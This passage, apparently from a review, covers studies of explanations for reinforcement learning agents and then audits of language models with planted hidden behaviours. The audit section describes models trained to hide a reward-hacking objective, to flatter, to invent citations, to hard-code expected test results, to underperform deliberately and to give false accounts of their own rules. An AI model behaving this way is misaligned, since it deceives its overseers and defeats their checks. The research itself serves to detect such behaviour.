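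The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the explanations also differ in other ways. The video shows the agent playing, and no control group watched ordinary play, so the video's success may mean only that people can infer a goal from behaviour. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal.

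Participants' ratings did not track their accuracy. They said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, although they answered correctly about half as often with it. They rated the forecast lowest, although their accuracy with it was second highest. With SARFA, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right. With the video, however, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for unconfident answers to 60% for very confident ones, excluding five "very unconfident" answers.

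### Explanations that suit the question

Other studies have found larger benefits, typically when the explanation bears directly on the question. Septon and colleagues asked participants which of two rewards influenced an agent more, such as the reward for driving fast or the one for keeping to the right-hand lane. They analysed answers from 127 people for a highway simulation and 159 for Pac-Man. Each participant saw moments from the agent's play, which the researchers selected either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method for finding situations where the choice of action matters most. Two of the four groups also saw charts of the expected return from each part of the reward.

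The charts improved accuracy in both settings. HIGHLIGHTS helped overall only in Pac-Man, and only for people who had no charts. Combining the two may have helped with a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who had both compared these rewards correctly 55% of the time, versus 44% for those who saw charts of random moments. With only about 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

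Septon and colleagues suggest that the charts may have matched the question too closely. In Pac-Man, the researchers determined each agent's true priorities partly from the values shown in the charts, so participants could do well by reading a chart correctly, even if they could not have predicted what the agent would do. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, participants' ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. Satisfaction was about the same in all four highway groups, although accuracy differed.

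In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find the cause of a failure. Their agent gathers ingredients and makes coffee in a small grid world. It has a world model, a network that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The researchers trained another network to work backwards and draw the situation that would normally come before a desired action.

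In each of four scenarios, the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent had difficulty. The 70 participants watched a video, looked at four snapshots and chose a cause from 16 combinations of object and event. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. This group chose the correct cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the other group. The hardest case was the removal of an object the recipe did not need, which was identified by 27% of participants with the pictures and 3% of those without. The group with pictures also reported more trust and satisfaction and less mental effort.

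However, Singh and colleagues deliberately trained agents that could cope with only one arrangement of the world. The pictures showed roughly that arrangement, so participants could find the fault by comparing two images. An ordinary photograph of the original world might have worked just as well. The study also didn't test whether participants could use what they had learned to get the agent working again.

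In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations helped people predict an agent's next action. They copied the agent's policy into a decision tree and had a language model turn the series of tests that led to an action into a sentence. The agents moved through a simulated disaster site, clearing rubble and treating victims. The 29 participants predicted the next action without an explanation and then again with one.

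The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with these explanations as with none, and 14 times as high as with explanations from a language model that had seen only recorded situations and actions. These figures suggest that the second kind of explanation was worse than none. One reason may be that the language model relied on an assumption. In a separate check on ambiguous situations where the agent was exploring, it described the agent as rescuing people and never identified the strategy correctly. When given the path through the tree, it was right 90% of the time.

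Participants nevertheless showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. Some said in interviews that they liked an explanation even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent. They also couldn't reliably spot false statements. The agents followed hand-written strategies, which a decision tree can probably copy more easily than a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

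### From games to assistants

None of these four studies used an assistant. Their agents played games, drove simulated cars or moved around a grid, and most of the participants were online workers or students. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that the main users of explanations in companies are engineers debugging a model. An engineer would know more about rewards than these participants did, but would face a harder question than choosing among four goals. User studies of any kind are uncommon in the field. Milani and colleagues found them in only 16 of 74 papers, according to Towers and colleagues.

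A 2021 study by Olson and colleagues, summarised by Rachum and colleagues, tested whether explanations helped non-experts find a real flaw in a trained policy. The policy controlled a Space Invaders agent that could not see the position of its own ship. The share of participants who identified this flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw how changes to the screen would alter the agent's actions. A similar test for the booking assistant could give engineers a version with a known fault and measure how often they find it with and without each explanation.

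### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In similar tests with language models, researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a model and measure whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model an objective based on reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

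The result shows that investigators can uncover a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to show which tools are best. The same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. In another study (Taylor et al., 2025), investigators who could only talk to the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests.

Two newer benchmarks, *AuditBench* and *Pando*, replace the teams with language models so that researchers can run thousands of audits. According to Rachum and colleagues, *AuditBench* shows that tools that do well in isolation often fail to help an auditing agent, and *Pando* shows that most "white-box" methods, which use a model's weights or activations, fail to beat a prompting baseline with the same budget. Both summaries are broadly right but have important exceptions.

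### Which tools helped an auditing agent

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours. One model flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and documents describing it. They used two methods to train the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. The combinations produced 56 models.

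The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one additional tool. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. Three simple techniques made no difference when the auditor had to apply them itself (34.5–35.0%): having the model continue raw text, having it write the user's next message, and choosing the first words of its reply. When a second language model generated many varied prompts for the same techniques, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output, which let the auditor see many more of the model's replies.

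None of the white-box tools did as well as these. On the models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models penalised for confessing during training, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. Steering the models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% overall, partly because the models then confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor investigated those instead of the real ones.

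In some cases a white-box tool made a large difference. The auditor discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. The auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 audits with a tool that describes activations in words, but in 15 with the best prompting tools.

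Useful output from a tool did not always lead to a successful audit, for several reasons. In two thirds of the audits that offered text continuation, the auditor never tried it. Sometimes the auditor had the evidence but did not recognise its significance. For example, one model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this cheating.

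### Predicting a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled whether a model's explanation of its own decisions was true. They trained 720 versions of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model received ten named fields and followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves.

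An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 other cases. The auditor could also receive the output of one explanation method for the same ten decisions. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Extra information | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
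| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Most white-box methods failed to beat a baseline that used only the ten decisions, with no special prompting. The exceptions were gradients and relevance patching, a related method that passes relevance scores back through the network. The logit lens, which converts intermediate activations into scores for words, added almost nothing, and nor did the sparse autoencoder add much. Circuit tracing, which follows paths of influence through the network, sometimes made predictions worse. When a model's self-explanations were truthful, they worked better than any white-box method.

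Relevance patching helped more in finding which fields a rule used than in raising overall accuracy, since an auditor can know that price matters without knowing the cut-off. In models not trained to explain their decisions, it raised the F1 score for finding the fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. A simple program that did not look inside the models also did well. It took a majority vote among decision trees that fitted the ten decisions and reached 78.5% accuracy on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. But the program had the advantage of being given the rule's form.

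Zhong and colleagues also examined why the methods differed, using fields with two possible values in the car-buying task. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in the relevance scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens scores. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored, so they reflected the task more than the decision.

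The logit lens helped little in either benchmark, and sparse autoencoders helped only in isolated cases. *AuditBench* did not test gradients or relevance patching, so it can't show whether the main exception in *Pando* would hold for a larger model with a less tidy behaviour. In both benchmarks, the researchers planted the behaviours rather than letting them develop through trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. An assistant's habit of not reading bookings back, learned because of a small penalty per turn, might be harder to detect.

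### Scoring explanations by repairs

Finding a fault is only useful if someone can then fix it. Rachum and colleagues propose EvalXRL, a benchmark in which a language model that writes code receives a broken reinforcement learning agent and one explanation method. The model can use the method as often as its budget allows, change the code, retrain the agent and submit the result. The benchmark is a design, with no results yet.

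If P is the agent's performance, the repair score is

score = (P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where P_clean is the performance of an agent without the fault. Suppose that a booking assistant normally completes 80% of calls, a fault lowers this to 40%, and a repair raises it to 70%. The score is 30/40, or 0.75. If the coding model reaches 0.60 without any explanation method, the method gets credit for only 0.15. As an approximate upper limit, other runs would give the coding model a description of the fault.

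The proposed faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high in a data centre, and a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 for an agent that collects treasure. With the correct factor, a large treasure worth 10 points and six steps away has a present value of about 9.4, while a small one worth 1 point and two steps away has a present value of 0.98. With the faulty factor, the values are 0.007 and 0.09, so the agent goes for the small treasure. Separate reward estimates for the two kinds of treasure could expose this fault. But the coding model can also read the source code, where a discount factor of 0.3 would look suspicious to anyone familiar with reinforcement learning, so an explanation may add little in this case.

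Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, by drawing attention to a symptom that isn't the cause. The reward-based score should detect this, but it doesn't show whether the coding model understood the fault, because a change to the training could raise performance for unrelated reasons. The score also depends on how well the researchers write the instructions for each method. A method that helps a language model may not help a person, and the researchers plan to compare the coding model's verdicts with those of about 12 people who have programming experience. They also suggest a version of the benchmark that plants faults in language models, which would be closer to a tool-calling assistant than data-centre cooling is.
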